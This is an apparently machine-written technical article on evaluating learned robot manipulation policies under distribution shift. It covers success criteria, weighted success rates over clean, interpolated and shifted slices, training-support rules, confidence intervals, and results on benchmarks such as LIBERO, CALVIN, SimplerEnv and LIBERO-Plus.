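# Evaluating Learned Robot Policies under Distribution Shift: Slicing Rollouts and Reporting Uncertainty

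## What a rollout evaluation measures and how conditions shift

A learned robot policy is a program that turns camera images, joint readings and often a written instruction into robot actions. It learns to do this from data instead of following hand-written rules. Many current policies for robot arms are neural networks trained to reproduce the actions of people who steered the robot through a task many times. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy starts from a model already trained on images and text, which helps it follow written instructions. Engineers judge such policies mainly by running them and counting successes. The resulting success rate depends on the policy, but also on the conditions of the runs, the rule for calling a run a success, and chance.

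A rollout is one complete run of a task, such as a robot arm placing a cup on a shelf, from a set start to success, failure or timeout. The initial condition is everything the operator fixes before the arm moves: the cup's position and the direction of its handle, the other objects on the table, the lamps, the camera mounts, the arm's starting pose, and the wording of the instruction. A factor is a property the operator can vary on its own, such as the cup's position.

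The success criterion also needs care. "The cup is on the shelf" doesn't settle how to score a cup that topples a second after release, or one that the arm dropped and picked up again. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) recall watching a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate above the table, and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two of the three authors present scored the run a failure, and the third scored it a success. They recommend writing the full criterion in advance and having someone else do the scoring, because a second person notices the gaps. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, add that the criterion must cover time limits, retries, aborted runs and human help, since a 90% success rate with retries is a different result from 90% at the first attempt. A usable rule for the cup might be that,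 within 60 seconds and without human contact, the cup stands upright on the shelf and the gripper has let go, with retries allowed.

### The success rate as an average over conditions

With the criterion settled, each rollout yields a 1 or a 0. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, define the performance of a policy as an expectation over a distribution of environments. If $D$ is the distribution of initial conditions, $X$ one condition drawn from it, and $Y(X)$ the outcome of a rollout from that condition, the success rate is

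$$p(D) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\,[\,Y(X)\,].$$

The definition includes $D$ because "this policy places the cup 80% of the time" is meaningless unless we know which cups, positions, lamps and cameras the 80% averages over, and how often each occurs. In many laboratories, nobody writes $D$ down, and it depends on the habits of whoever puts the cup back on the table between rollouts.

A slice is a group of rollouts that the evaluator defines in advance by their conditions and reports separately. If the slices do not overlap and together cover every condition in $D$, the overall rate is a weighted sum of the slice rates:

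$$p(D) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, p_k, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1,$$

where $w_k$ is the share of $D$ that falls in slice $k$ and $p_k$ is the success rate inside that slice. The slice rates carry the information about the policy. The weights come from the person who designed the test.

The shirt-folding trials of Kress-Gazit and colleagues show how much the overall success rate depends on the weights. They ran two policies from five starting arrangements of the shirt, with five rollouts per arrangement. Policy A succeeded in 18 of 25 rollouts (72%) and policy B in 20 of 25 (80%). Both policies succeeded every time from three of the arrangements. From the two hard arrangements, A succeeded in 3 of 10 rollouts and B in 5 of 10. The weighted sums reproduce the published figures: $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.72$ for A, and $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.80$ for B. If the hard arrangements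 had made up four fifths of the test, the same slice rates would have given 44% for A and 60% for B. If the experimenters had accidentally run A only from easy arrangements and B only from hard ones, A would have scored 100% and B 50%.

Simulated benchmarks remove some of this freedom, because every laboratory can run the same tasks from the same starts. Four of them recur throughout the literature on robot evaluation:

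- LIBERO is a set of language-instructed tasks for a single arm, in four suites of ten tasks that vary spatial relations, objects, goals and task length. The usual test runs each task 50 times from official starting states, 2,000 rollouts in all.
- CALVIN gives the policy chains of five instructions at a table with blocks and scores the average number completed in a row. In its most common protocol, training uses three scenes and testing a fourth.
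- SimplerEnv rebuilds two real robot set-ups in simulation, so that developers can test policies trained on real-world recordings without the hardware.
- RoboCasa consists of kitchen tasks in scenes that a program generates with varied layouts and objects.

LIBERO is the dominant benchmark in robot manipulation. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) counts 79 preprints with LIBERO results in March 2026 alone.

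Even on a fixed benchmark, the overall success rate depends on how the tasks are weighted. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepInsight II*, reran the VLA policy π0.5 on RoboCasa365, a benchmark from the same family as RoboCasa. The policy succeeded in 41.67% of 900 rollouts of single-skill tasks, 6.13% of 800 rollouts of composite tasks that the training data included, and 2.13% of 800 rollouts of composite tasks that it did not. Weighting by rollouts gives the headline figure of 17.64%, while weighting the three groups equally would give 16.64% for the same policy. A buyer who needs only composite tasks should expect about 4%.

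### Distribution shift and the three slices

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a policy was trained on and the conditions it later runs in. Describing it precisely requires knowing the training support, which is the set of factor values and combinations of values that the training data covers. Suppose the demonstrators of the cup task placed the cup on twenty marked spots across a 40 by 30 centimetre area, always with the same camera mount and lamps.

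A rollout belongs to the clean slice if it reproduces those conditions as closely as possible, with the cup on one of the marked spots. A rollout is interpolated if the cup is between the spots but inside the same area, so that nobody demonstrated its exact position but it lies within the range that training covered. A rollout belongs to the shifted slice if at least one factor lies outside the training support, for instance because someone has moved the camera ten centimetres to the side. Real data sets vary in many factors at once, often without records, so the slices are harder to separate than in this example.

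Published tests include all three kinds. The standard LIBERO protocol is close to a clean slice because, according to Gao and colleagues, it tests learned tasks from the benchmark's own starting states and does not necessarily withhold any factor. Jiang and colleagues test interpolation in CALVIN, where blocks may start anywhere within a range of poses during training but always start in the same poses in the released test. When they redrew the block poses from the training range and changed nothing else, the policy X-VLA fell from an average of 4.17 completed tasks out of five to 3.14. Both tests used a scene absent from training, so the comparison isolates the effect of the block poses and does not measure the effect of the scene. Because the new poses came from the training range, Jiang and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that policies had fitted the benchmark's narrow test conditions.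 *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) tests shifted conditions by varying the hardware set-up around LIBERO tasks. On the Spatial suite, π0.5 succeeded in 98.4% of rollouts with the nominal set-up and in 75.2% after a large change of camera position.

### Why imitation-learned policies are sensitive to shift

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action from each observation. It assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as training inputs. This assumption fails on a robot because each action changes what the cameras record next. If the gripper drifts two centimetres off the demonstrated path, the next image may show a position that appears in no demonstration. The policy's next action is then less reliable, and the drift tends to grow.

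Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classic bound on the damage. Let the policy choose a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ per step, measured on the states that the demonstrator visits, and let the task last $T$ steps. In the worst case a single mistake carries the robot into states where every later action is wrong as well. A first mistake at step $t$ then costs up to $T - t + 1$ wrong steps. Adding $\epsilon (T - t + 1)$ over all steps gives $\epsilon T(T+1)/2$, which never exceeds $T^2\epsilon$. The theorem takes the form

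$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \epsilon,$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost of a rollout, $\hat{\pi}$ the learned policy and $\pi^*$ the demonstrator. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, mistakes without any after-effects would cost 0.1 wrong steps per rollout on average, while the bound permits 10. Some tasks do show this quadratic growth, though many are more forgiving. The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose, an algorithm called DAgger, asks the expert to label the states that the learned policy itself reaches, so that training data exists where the policy actually goes.

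The argument above counts actions as right or wrong, but robot commands are continuous. For continuous actions, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the error during execution can exceed the error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves. Their proof covers smooth policies that are deterministic or add only a fixed kind of noise. It does not cover policies that commit to several actions at a time (action chunking) or many of those that sample their actions from a diffusion model. Both techniques are popular in robot learning, and both reduced the error in the paper's simulations. Simchowitz et al. also prove that plain cloning keeps the error small if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the intended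 path. The size of the error therefore depends on the policy's design and data, and only rollouts can measure it for a given policy.

*RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how well policies recover after earlier actions have thrown a task off course. It replayed the recorded actions from LIBERO rollouts until the task was off course, then handed control to the policy under test with a fresh allowance of steps. UnifoLM succeeded in 98.83% of rollouts from standard starts and 48.00% from the deviated states, while π0.5 succeeded in 94.17% and 64.40%. The study used only deviated states from which four reference policies together succeeded in 2 to 18 of 20 attempts, so the 48% doesn't estimate how often UnifoLM recovers from an everyday slip. The reversal in the two policies' ranking is less affected by this selection, because both faced the same states.

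Held-out demonstrations, the usual test data of supervised learning, cannot reveal such failures. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) reports rollouts of four kinds of policy on a low-cost arm. In the most common failure, the arm never left its rest pose. This happened in 47% of the rollouts of SmolVLA, a small VLA policy, and in 96% of those of a diffusion policy trained on recordings with an idle stretch at the start. No held-out demonstration contains this failure, because the demonstrator always moved the arm. Cutting the idle stretch out of the training recordings raised the diffusion policy's successes from 2 in 40 rollouts to 34 in 70.

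A slice label such as "clean" describes only the conditions at the start of a rollout. The policy's own errors can still lead it into unfamiliar states. Moving the camera makes errors more likely from the first step, and the later effects of those errors can make many more rollouts fail even when the image has changed only modestly.

### Sampling error and what an interval covers

The number of successes varies between batches of rollouts even when the set-up stays the same, and this variation is called sampling error. A policy that places the cup in half of all rollouts over the long run will score exactly 10 out of 20 in fewer than one batch in five, and about 96% of batches will score between 6 and 14. Sampling error matters because physical tests are small, usually 20 to 40 trials according to Badithela and colleagues. Gao and colleagues note that with 20 trials, a gap between success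 rates of 60% and 70% may be only noise.

A confidence interval expresses the scatter as a range around the observed rate. If the whole experiment were repeated many times, the ranges computed this way would contain the true rate in a stated share of cases, usually 95%. The 95% describes the procedure, since any single range either contains the true rate or misses it. Slicing makes intervals wider because each slice has fewer rollouts. For example, forty rollouts in four equal slices leave ten for each, and a test plan has to allow for that.

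The guarantee applies only to the distribution that the rollouts came from. Kress-Gazit and colleagues encountered this limit by accident. Policy A had succeeded in 13 of 20 rollouts from four of the five shirt arrangements, which gives a standard 95% interval of about 41% to 85% if the rollouts are treated as independent. After the laboratory was reorganised, they ran two more rollouts from each of the same four arrangements, and all eight failed. Bad luck is a poor explanation for a result so far outside that range. They suspect a distribution shift, some change in the surroundings that matching the shirt's position did not control. The earlier interval may have been correct for the laboratory before the reorganisation. An interval also does not account for a badly chosen success criterion, and it is too narrow if the rollouts share hidden causes of failure and the calculation treats them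 as independent.

More rollouts shrink the interval but help little when the test is too easy, as clean LIBERO now is. In the comparison table of *Beyond Which* (2026), OpenVLA, a widely used VLA policy from 2024, averages 76.5% over the four suites, while the best entries from 2026 score between 98% and 99%. *ThinkWAM* (2026) reports 1,974 successes in 2,000 rollouts, which leaves only 26 failures to improve on. In the weighted sum, the benchmark puts practically all of its weight on clean conditions, where the slice rates of strong policies are all close to 1, so policies that differ widely under other conditions receive nearly the same score. In the *DeepInsight II* reruns by Li and colleagues, π0.5 averaged 96.55% on clean LIBERO, and OpenVLA-OFT, a retuned version of OpenVLA, averaged 96.90%. On LIBERO-Plus, which perturbs the camera, the lighting, the robot's starting pose and four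 other factors, they scored 84.3% and 68.7%, respectively.

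## Drawing the borders between clean, interpolated and shifted conditions

A success rate for a shifted slice means little without a statement of what the conditions shifted away from. The reference point is the training data, so an evaluator has to study that data before planning the test. The work has four steps:

1. List the factors that could affect the outcome and that the operator can set or measure. For the cup task, they run from the cup's position to the wording of the instruction.
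2. Record which values of each factor occur in the training data, and in which combinations. If nobody wrote them down, the first image of each demonstration usually shows most of them.
3. Label every planned test condition factor by factor. A factor gets the label 0 if its value reproduces a demonstrated one within a stated tolerance, 1 if the value is new but inside the training support, and 2 if it lies outside.
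4. Derive the slice from the labels and save the list before the first rollout.

If $\ell_j(x)$ is the label of factor $j$ in condition $x$, the largest label determines the slice:

$$\text{slice}(x) = \max_j \ell_j(x),$$

where 0 means clean, 1 interpolated and 2 shifted. Suppose the cup stands between two marked spots and someone has moved the camera ten centimetres. The position gets a 1 and the camera a 2, so the rollout belongs to the shifted slice. The separate labels should stay in the record, because a failure here may come from the camera, from the new position or from the two together.

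The clean slice's tolerance should match how precisely the operator can place objects. If operators can only return the cup to within 5 mm of its position, they can't reliably meet a tolerance of 1 mm. At the outer border, it helps to leave an untested strip slightly wider than the placement error, so that a misplaced object doesn't move a rollout into a different slice.

Saving the list in advance keeps people from reassigning rollouts after seeing the outcomes. They are likely to check failures more closely than successes, which would inflate the clean rate. Suppose 16 of 20 clean rollouts succeed, a rate of 80%. If someone later watches the videos and decides that the cup was outside the training area in two of the failures, removing those two raises the clean rate to 16 out of 18, or 89%.

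### What counts as inside the training support

The third step depends on a rule for what counts as "inside", and the common rules disagree. Suppose that on Monday the demonstrators of the cup task placed the cup 0 to 20 cm from the left edge of the area and turned its handle by 0 to 45 degrees. On Tuesday they placed it 20 to 40 cm from the edge and turned the handle by 45 to 90 degrees. Over the two days they covered every position from 0 to 40 cm and every angle from 0 to 90 degrees, but they never placed the cup on the far right with its handle at 10 degrees.

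The simplest rule counts a condition as inside the training data if each factor falls within its own demonstrated range, ignoring combinations. A stricter rule requires the condition to lie in the convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of demonstrated conditions, $x = \sum_i \lambda_i x_i$ with $\lambda_i \ge 0$ and $\sum_i \lambda_i = 1$. On a plot of position against angle, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the demonstrations. Joint coverage is stricter still, because the evaluator divides the plot into cells and counts a condition as inside only if its cell contains a demonstration. Instead of a yes-or-no rule, the evaluator can measure the distance to the nearest demonstrated condition, after dividing each factor by a typical spread so that centimetres and degrees are comparable.

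The table applies these rules to four test conditions. To compute the distance, we divide position by 40 cm and angle by 90 degrees, and we assume that the two days' demonstrations densely fill their blocks.

| Cup position and handle angle | Range per factor | Convex hull | Joint coverage | Distance to the covered area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm, 20° | inside | inside | inside | 0 |
| 25 cm, 20° | inside | inside | outside | 0.125 |
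| 35 cm, 10° | inside | outside | outside | 0.375 |
| 45 cm, 60° | outside | outside | outside | 0.125 |

The cup at 35 cm with its handle at 10 degrees passes the range rule, even though it is the farthest of the four from anything demonstrated. The cup at 45 cm is only 5 cm beyond a familiar situation but fails every rule. Missing combinations matter because they can let a policy learn a shortcut. In these demonstrations, a cup on the right always has its handle turned past 45 degrees, so a policy could learn to infer the grasp from the cup's position alone. It would then succeed throughout the training data but fail at 35 cm and 10 degrees.

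Each rule also has a practical limit. Ranges and hulls need numeric factors, so they don't work for categories such as mug and saucepan. With ten factors, the box of ranges has 1,024 corners, and a few hundred demonstrations come near only some of them, so the hull leaves out much of the box. Joint coverage becomes sparse with even fewer factors, since six factors with five bins each make 15,625 cells. A workable compromise is to use ranges for factors that the demonstrators varied independently, and to check joint coverage only for pairs that may have varied together, as position and handle did here. Such a pair can be listed as a separate factor. The cup at 35 cm and 10 degrees then gets a 2 for the pair and falls into the shifted slice, where it is worth reporting on a separate line.

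In research on policies that receive an explicit goal, this case is called "stitching". *Bilinear Flow Policy* (Jung, Sangeetha and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes stitching, where training included both the current state and the goal but never together, from generalisation to goals outside the training support. The two can require different remedies, since stitching may need only a new arrangement of familiar movements.

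The split between interpolation and extrapolation is older than VLA policies. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) used it to test reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards. The study varied physical parameters of simulated tasks, such as the length of a pole that a cart has to balance. Some agents trained with every parameter at its default value, and others with values drawn from a box around the defaults. The tests used values from the same box or more extreme ones. Training and testing in the box counted as interpolation, while testing beyond an agent's training conditions counted as extrapolation. A test in the box was therefore extrapolation for agents trained only at the defaults, so a slice label always refers to a particular training set. Standard algorithms generally coped better with the changes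 than two methods designed to handle them.

### Borders built into the training data

The cleanest way to know where the border lies is to create it by withholding data. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Critical Interval MSE*, using a simulated data set of 49 tasks and roughly 10,000 demonstrations in which objects start at random positions inside a rectangle. They drew a smaller rectangle inside it and removed every demonstration with objects outside the smaller one. The removed demonstrations became test data for unfamiliar layouts, and most of the rest became training data. For the rollouts, they used rejection sampling, drawing layouts from the large rectangle and redrawing any with objects inside the small one. The test layouts therefore come from a frame around the training area. The robot can certainly reach this frame, because people had demonstrated the tasks there.

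With several objects, the rejection rule can require either that all of them land in the frame between the inner and outer rectangles or that at least one does. Suppose the inner rectangle measures 80% of the outer one on each side, and so covers 64% of its area. A single object lands in the frame in 36% of draws. With two objects, both land there in 13% of draws, and at least one does in 59%. A test in which both objects are displaced is harder than one in which the second may sit in its usual place, so evaluators need to state which rule they used when they report results.

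Huang and colleagues handled appearance and skill separately. They replayed existing demonstrations under 15 × 6 combinations of new backgrounds and table textures, which changes a scene's look but not its layout. They also excluded five skills from training entirely. Each border therefore concerns one kind of change, which makes a failure easier to attribute. However, the method leaves a smaller training set, and only someone who trains the policy can use it.

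Jung and colleagues withheld goal regions from the demonstrations for two tasks on a physical arm. In one task the robot puts a mug on a plate, and the policy receives the plate's position as its goal. All 127 demonstrations kept the plate in one part of the table, and the shifted tests placed it outside the bounding box of the demonstrated positions. In the other task the robot inserts a pipette into a test tube in a 4 × 8 rack. The demonstrations used 10 holes in a 2 × 5 block, and the shifted tests used the other 22. A rack makes an unusually good border because its holes are 36 mm apart, so it is clear which one held the tube.

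Success rates differed greatly between familiar and withheld plate positions. A standard goal-conditioned policy placed the mug in 86% of rollouts with familiar positions and 18% with withheld ones, and its rates for the pipette were 83% and 18%. The policy that Jung and colleagues propose reached 98% and 51% with the mug, and 97% and 50% with the pipette. When only the goal had changed, the standard policy often failed while grasping the mug or the pipette, although these started in the same place as in training. Labeling a condition by the factor that shifted therefore doesn't predict the stage of the task at which the policy will fail.

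Bounding boxes can also leave some conditions untested. In one simulated task in *Bilinear Flow Policy*, the robot carries a cube to a target. Both of the target's horizontal coordinates lie between 0 and 10 cm in training and between −10 and 0 cm in the shifted test. Targets with one coordinate inside the training range and one outside it appear in neither set. Testing them would show whether success falls as soon as one coordinate leaves the training range or only when both do.

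### Borders measured after the data exists

Many evaluators inherit a data set and cannot withhold any of it from training, but they can still measure how far a test condition lies from it. In *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn*, Kim, Yeom and colleagues (2026) used 398 of their 442 physical-arm demonstrations for training. They used a detector to locate the target object and its container in the first image of each episode, then computed the distance from each test layout to the nearest training layout. For comparison, they computed how far training layouts lie from one another, using the same detector so that its errors affected both figures.

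In tests where the robot had to open a pot and put an object inside, the median distance was 51 mm, compared with 27 mm among the training layouts. In tests with a bowl, it was 32 mm, compared with 37 mm. The ratio of test to training distance is more informative than the distances themselves. The pot layouts, with a ratio of 1.9, were clearly farther from the demonstrations than the demonstrations were from each other, while the bowl layouts, at 0.9, were within the training distribution even though nobody had demonstrated them exactly. The first image is therefore enough to decide which side of the border a condition falls on, provided that the comparison accounts for the spacing of the training layouts.

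A test far from the training data in one factor doesn't necessarily isolate that factor. Kim and colleagues point out that the pot tests also required an uncommon grasp of a small reflective knob and a longer sequence of movements. Their baseline policy succeeded in 71% of familiar trials and 39% of pot trials. All the familiar trials used bowls, so the 32-point gap reflects both a new layout and a different task. The proper comparison would have been pot trials with layouts close to the training ones.

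One can also define distance by what a particular policy has learned to use. The policy of Jung and colleagues handles an unseen goal by retrieving a training example and adjusting for the difference between the two. For this policy, a rack hole outside the training block may still be familiar if other training examples differ from each other by the same displacement. Jung and colleagues scored how well the training data covered each such difference, and the policy's action errors were larger where coverage was poor. The score helps predict where this policy will fail, but it would make a bad slice border in a comparison because the definition of "shifted" would then differ between policies.

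For most VLA policies, the hardest part is accounting for the pretraining data, which developers often keep private. Unknown data can enlarge the training support but cannot shrink it, so a condition inside the known data stays inside. A condition outside the known data may have appeared somewhere in pretraining, so its label 2 is provisional. Honest reporting therefore means stating in the table which data the labels refer to, for example "shifted relative to the 398 demonstrations used for fine-tuning", where fine-tuning means further training an existing model on data for a specific purpose.

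An evaluator can strengthen such a label by building objects or scenes that did not exist when the developer trained the model. If part of the training data is public, the evaluator can also search its instructions for the objects and actions in the test. A comparison can also hold the unknown part of the data constant. Kim and colleagues started all five of their policies from the same π0.5 checkpoint and trained them on the same demonstrations, so differences among the five cannot come from π0.5's earlier training data, although the absolute success rates might still depend on it.

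### Redrawing the starts inside the training range

The border, used so far to identify shifted conditions, can also be used to test interpolation. Jiang and colleagues ran the most detailed tests of this kind. In CALVIN, they ran the test with redrawn block poses, described earlier for X-VLA, on the official 1,000 instruction chains, and included two policies from 2024, GR-1 and RoboFlamingo. Each score is the average number of instructions completed out of five.

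| Policy | Released poses | Redrawn poses | Drop (95% interval) | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 4.17 | 3.14 | 1.03 (0.89 to 1.16) | 25% |
| GR-1 | 3.24 | 2.50 | 0.75 (0.62 to 0.87) | 23% |
| RoboFlamingo | 2.37 | 1.87 | 0.50 (0.37 to 0.62) | 21% |

None of the drops is due to chance. The share of chains completed fell from 70.9% to 45.9% for X-VLA, from 43.1% to 29.6% for GR-1 and from 20.9% to 14.5% for RoboFlamingo.

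In SimplerEnv, Jiang and colleagues changed a task in which a WidowX, a small robot arm, stacks a green block on a yellow one. The official test has 24 fixed starts. They ran each start 12 times to obtain their own reference score, then ran 288 rollouts under each of three changes. In the first, they reversed the instruction to yellow on green. In the second, they started the blocks on support blocks instead of on the table. In the third, they randomized the block positions and the arm's starting pose. The table gives success rates in per cent for four VLA policies.

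| Condition | CogACT-Base | InternVLA-M1 | X-VLA (WidowX version) | Dexbotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official starts | 20.8 | 25.3 | 59.7 | 44.8 |
| Reversed instruction | 9.7 | 16.0 | 53.1 | 47.6 |
| Raised blocks | 22.2 | 20.8 | 31.3 | 27.4 |
| Redrawn positions and arm pose | 10.8 | 16.0 | 55.6 | 38.9 |

Only six of the twelve differences have a 95% interval that excludes zero. These are the losses of the two weaker policies under the reversed instruction and the redrawn positions, and the losses of the two stronger policies with raised blocks. Even these intervals may be too narrow, because they treat repeated runs from the same 24 starts as independent.

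On LIBERO, by contrast, scores barely changed when Jiang and colleagues generated new starting states with the benchmark's own generator and ran 10,000 rollouts per policy. Spatial Forcing went from 97.8% to 97.2%, SimVLA from 97.3% to 97.6%, and π0.5 from 97.6% to 97.4%. Scores also changed little on CALVIN, by at most 0.11 instructions, when the instruction chains were new but the block poses stayed the same. The policies had evidently not memorised the particular starting states or chains in the official files. But the new LIBERO starting states come from the same narrow region as the old ones, so the result doesn't show how the policies would handle wider variation in object positions.

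### Overfitting, harder starts or an unfamiliar scene

Jiang and colleagues extend their overfitting explanation to SimplerEnv and add that such overfitting can grow over time as policies become more closely tuned to a benchmark. They argue that the changed conditions lie inside the training distribution, so a drop in performance cannot be a failure to generalise beyond it. This argument does not account for difficulty, which varies within the training distribution. A random draw may put a block at the edge of the arm's reach or close to an obstacle. If the released poses happen to be easy, every policy will score lower on redrawn ones, even one whose developer never looked at the benchmark.

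The CALVIN results fit this alternative rather well. Jiang and colleagues note that later policies show greater drops, which is true in completed instructions but much less so in relative terms. A chain also magnifies small differences, because it ends at the first failure. If a policy completes each instruction with the same probability $q$, its expected score is

$$q + q^2 + q^3 + q^4 + q^5.$$

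Solving for $q$ gives per-instruction success rates of 94% with the released poses and 85% with the redrawn ones for X-VLA, 86% and 78% for GR-1, and 76% and 69% for RoboFlamingo. All three policies lost nearly a tenth of their success rate, as would happen if the new poses made about a tenth of the instructions too hard for any of them. The calculation is rough because instructions differ in difficulty. The policies also look less alike when compared by failure rate, since X-VLA's rose from 6% to 15%, a larger relative increase than RoboFlamingo's rise from 24% to 31%. Three policies, two of them from the same year, are too few to establish a trend over time either way.

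In CALVIN's unfamiliar test scene, the labelling procedure gives the block poses a 1 and the scene a 2, so every rollout belongs to the shifted slice, whether it uses the released poses or the redrawn ones. Jiang and colleagues compared two sets of conditions with identical labels, yet the scores differed by a quarter. A policy might handle the whole range of poses in its training scenes but lose that ability in a new scene, which would be weak generalisation after all.

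The claim that the SimplerEnv changes stay inside the training distribution rests on a search of BridgeData V2, a public collection of 53,192 demonstrations on a real WidowX. The word "tower" appears in 282 demonstrations, the instruction to put green on yellow in 41, and its reverse in 30. These counts support calling the changed instruction in-distribution, but they are weaker evidence for the raised blocks, because a mention of a tower doesn't establish that the block to be grasped started at an unusual height. Jiang and colleagues observe that the single fixed camera makes height hard to judge and may force policies to assume that every block is on the table. If so, the raised blocks are harder to perceive, regardless of what the developers did. The redrawn positions are the closest counterpart to the CALVIN test, and there the two strongest policies lost only 4 and 6 points, with intervals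 that include zero. If developers had progressively adapted their policies to the fixed starts, these two should have lost the most.

The drops do establish that the released CALVIN poses flatter all three policies: a score obtained with them overstates performance across the training range in that scene. Finding the cause requires a reference policy that cannot have adapted to the released test. Its developer would train it on the same three scenes, choose its settings and its final version using rollouts in those scenes only, and then run it once with the released poses and once with the redrawn ones. The quantity of interest is the difference between the two drops,

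$$\Delta_{\text{excess}} = (\text{drop of the published policy}) - (\text{drop of the reference policy}).$$

If X-VLA loses 1.03 instructions and a reference with a similar starting score loses 0.9, adaptation to the benchmark accounts for at most about 0.13. If the reference loses only 0.2, overfitting is the better explanation. The starting scores should be similar because the score of a policy that completes few instructions cannot fall far. To test whether the unfamiliar scene matters, evaluators could also place the blocks in the released and redrawn poses in the three training scenes. A drop of the same size there would suggest that the poses themselves are responsible, while a much smaller drop would suggest that the combination of new poses and a new scene is.

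## Choosing and grading the shifts

Evaluators cannot test every condition outside the training support, so they have to choose which factors to shift, how far, and in which combinations. The success rate on the shifted slice depends heavily on these choices.

### What a shift changes

*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) sorts shifts by how they change a policy's inputs and the actions required of it. A shift is visual if it changes the first camera images, semantic if it changes the instruction, and behavioural if an expert would have to act differently. A shift can be one or more of these types, which gives seven categories.

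| What changes | Example for the cup task |
|---|---|
| Vision | a new tablecloth |
| Meaning | "set the mug on the shelf" instead of "put the cup on the shelf" |
| Behaviour | a cup that looks the same but is much heavier |
| Vision and behaviour | a cup outside the demonstrated area |
| Meaning and behaviour | "put the cup in the sink", with the sink already in view |
| Vision and meaning | a blue cup, and an instruction that names the blue cup |
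| All three | a saucepan with its own instruction |

Within the categories, the taxonomy lists 22 axes, each a group of similar factors. Such a list is useful mainly for finding gaps in a test plan. For example, only two of the fifteen earlier works in the paper's table vary hidden object properties such as weight.

Gao, Belkhale and colleagues tried the scheme on a real arm with three VLA policies, four tasks and 55 shifted conditions from 13 axes. They recorded demonstrations in the test scene and defined each shift relative to those, because rebuilding a scene from another laboratory's data can introduce unintended shifts. Policies that did well on one visual axis tended to do well on the others (average correlation 0.84), but success on one semantic axis did not predict success on another (−0.07). With so few policies, these correlations are only a rough guide, but they suggest that an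 evaluator short of time might test one visual axis in place of several. The evaluator would still have to test rewording and references to an object's colour separately.

A shift's category also doesn't determine how hard it is. Moving the camera is a purely visual shift, since the arm must make the same movements as before, yet the policies performed worse under it than under other visual shifts.

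### Families of shifts and their average

Two sets of ready-made shifts for the LIBERO tasks appeared in October 2025. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) varies seven factors: object layout, the external camera, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background textures and image noise. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) varies five: the look and size of objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself and the surroundings.

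A family may mix shifts of different kinds. The layout family of LIBERO-Plus includes both added distractor objects, which are a visual shift, and displaced target objects, which also require different movements. For five of the ten policies that Fei and colleagues tested, performance dropped little with distractors and much more with displaced targets. The layout score therefore depends on the ratio of distractor cases to displaced-target cases.

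OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.1% of unmodified rollouts. Its success rate was 92.4% with new backgrounds, 85.8% with new lighting, 81.5% with reworded instructions, 77.1% with new layouts, 76.7% with image noise, 59.7% with new camera views and 37.2% with new starting poses. A laboratory would report 89% for this policy if it averaged only backgrounds and lighting, but 48% if it averaged only camera views and starting poses. The rate for reworded instructions needs particular care to interpret, because rewording would also barely change the success rate of a policy that ignores its instructions.

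The weak spots have changed since then. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2% with altered starting poses and 87.8% over all of LIBERO-Plus for a world-action model, a policy built on a model that predicts what the cameras will see next. New viewpoints and large scene rearrangements remain difficult for it.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), the successor to LIBERO-PRO, tested 17 policies on eight LIBERO tasks. The table shows success rates (%) for three of the strongest policies under its 22 kinds of shift that are fixed before the rollout. The last two rows show the published category scores after reweighting.

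| Category (kinds of shift) | MolmoAct2 | Cosmos Policy | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions such as object positions and obstacles (8) | 63.8 | 56.9 | 52.2 |
| Environment (7) | 85.0 | 89.3 | 86.1 |
| Observation, including the camera (3) | 65.1 | 70.8 | 35.7 |
| Execution of actions (1) | 0.0 | 4.2 | 86.7 |
| Robot state (2) | 85.0 | 82.5 | 98.3 |
| Language (1) | 94.6 | 93.3 | 97.1 |
| Published average | 71.2 | 70.8 | 68.7 |
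| Equal weight for each category | 65.6 | 66.2 | 76.0 |
| The same without execution | 78.7 | 78.6 | 73.9 |

The published average counts each kind of shift about equally, so the single execution shift makes up roughly a twentieth of the score. Weighting the categories equally instead reverses the order of the three policies, and leaving out the execution shift restores the original order. No weighting is correct in general. A buyer could set each weight $w_k$ to how often that shift occurs where the robot will work, which requires a separate rate for each family.

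Papers calculate average robustness differently. *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) says that the overall LIBERO-Plus score counts every test variant once, so families with more variants weigh more. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) takes the plain mean of four LIBERO-PRO families and omits the surroundings family. Shifted positions and changed tasks, where Zhou and colleagues had found policies close to collapse, carry half the weight in that mean. *VLS* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses only those two kinds of shift. "Average robustness on LIBERO-PRO" can therefore refer to different quantities in different papers.

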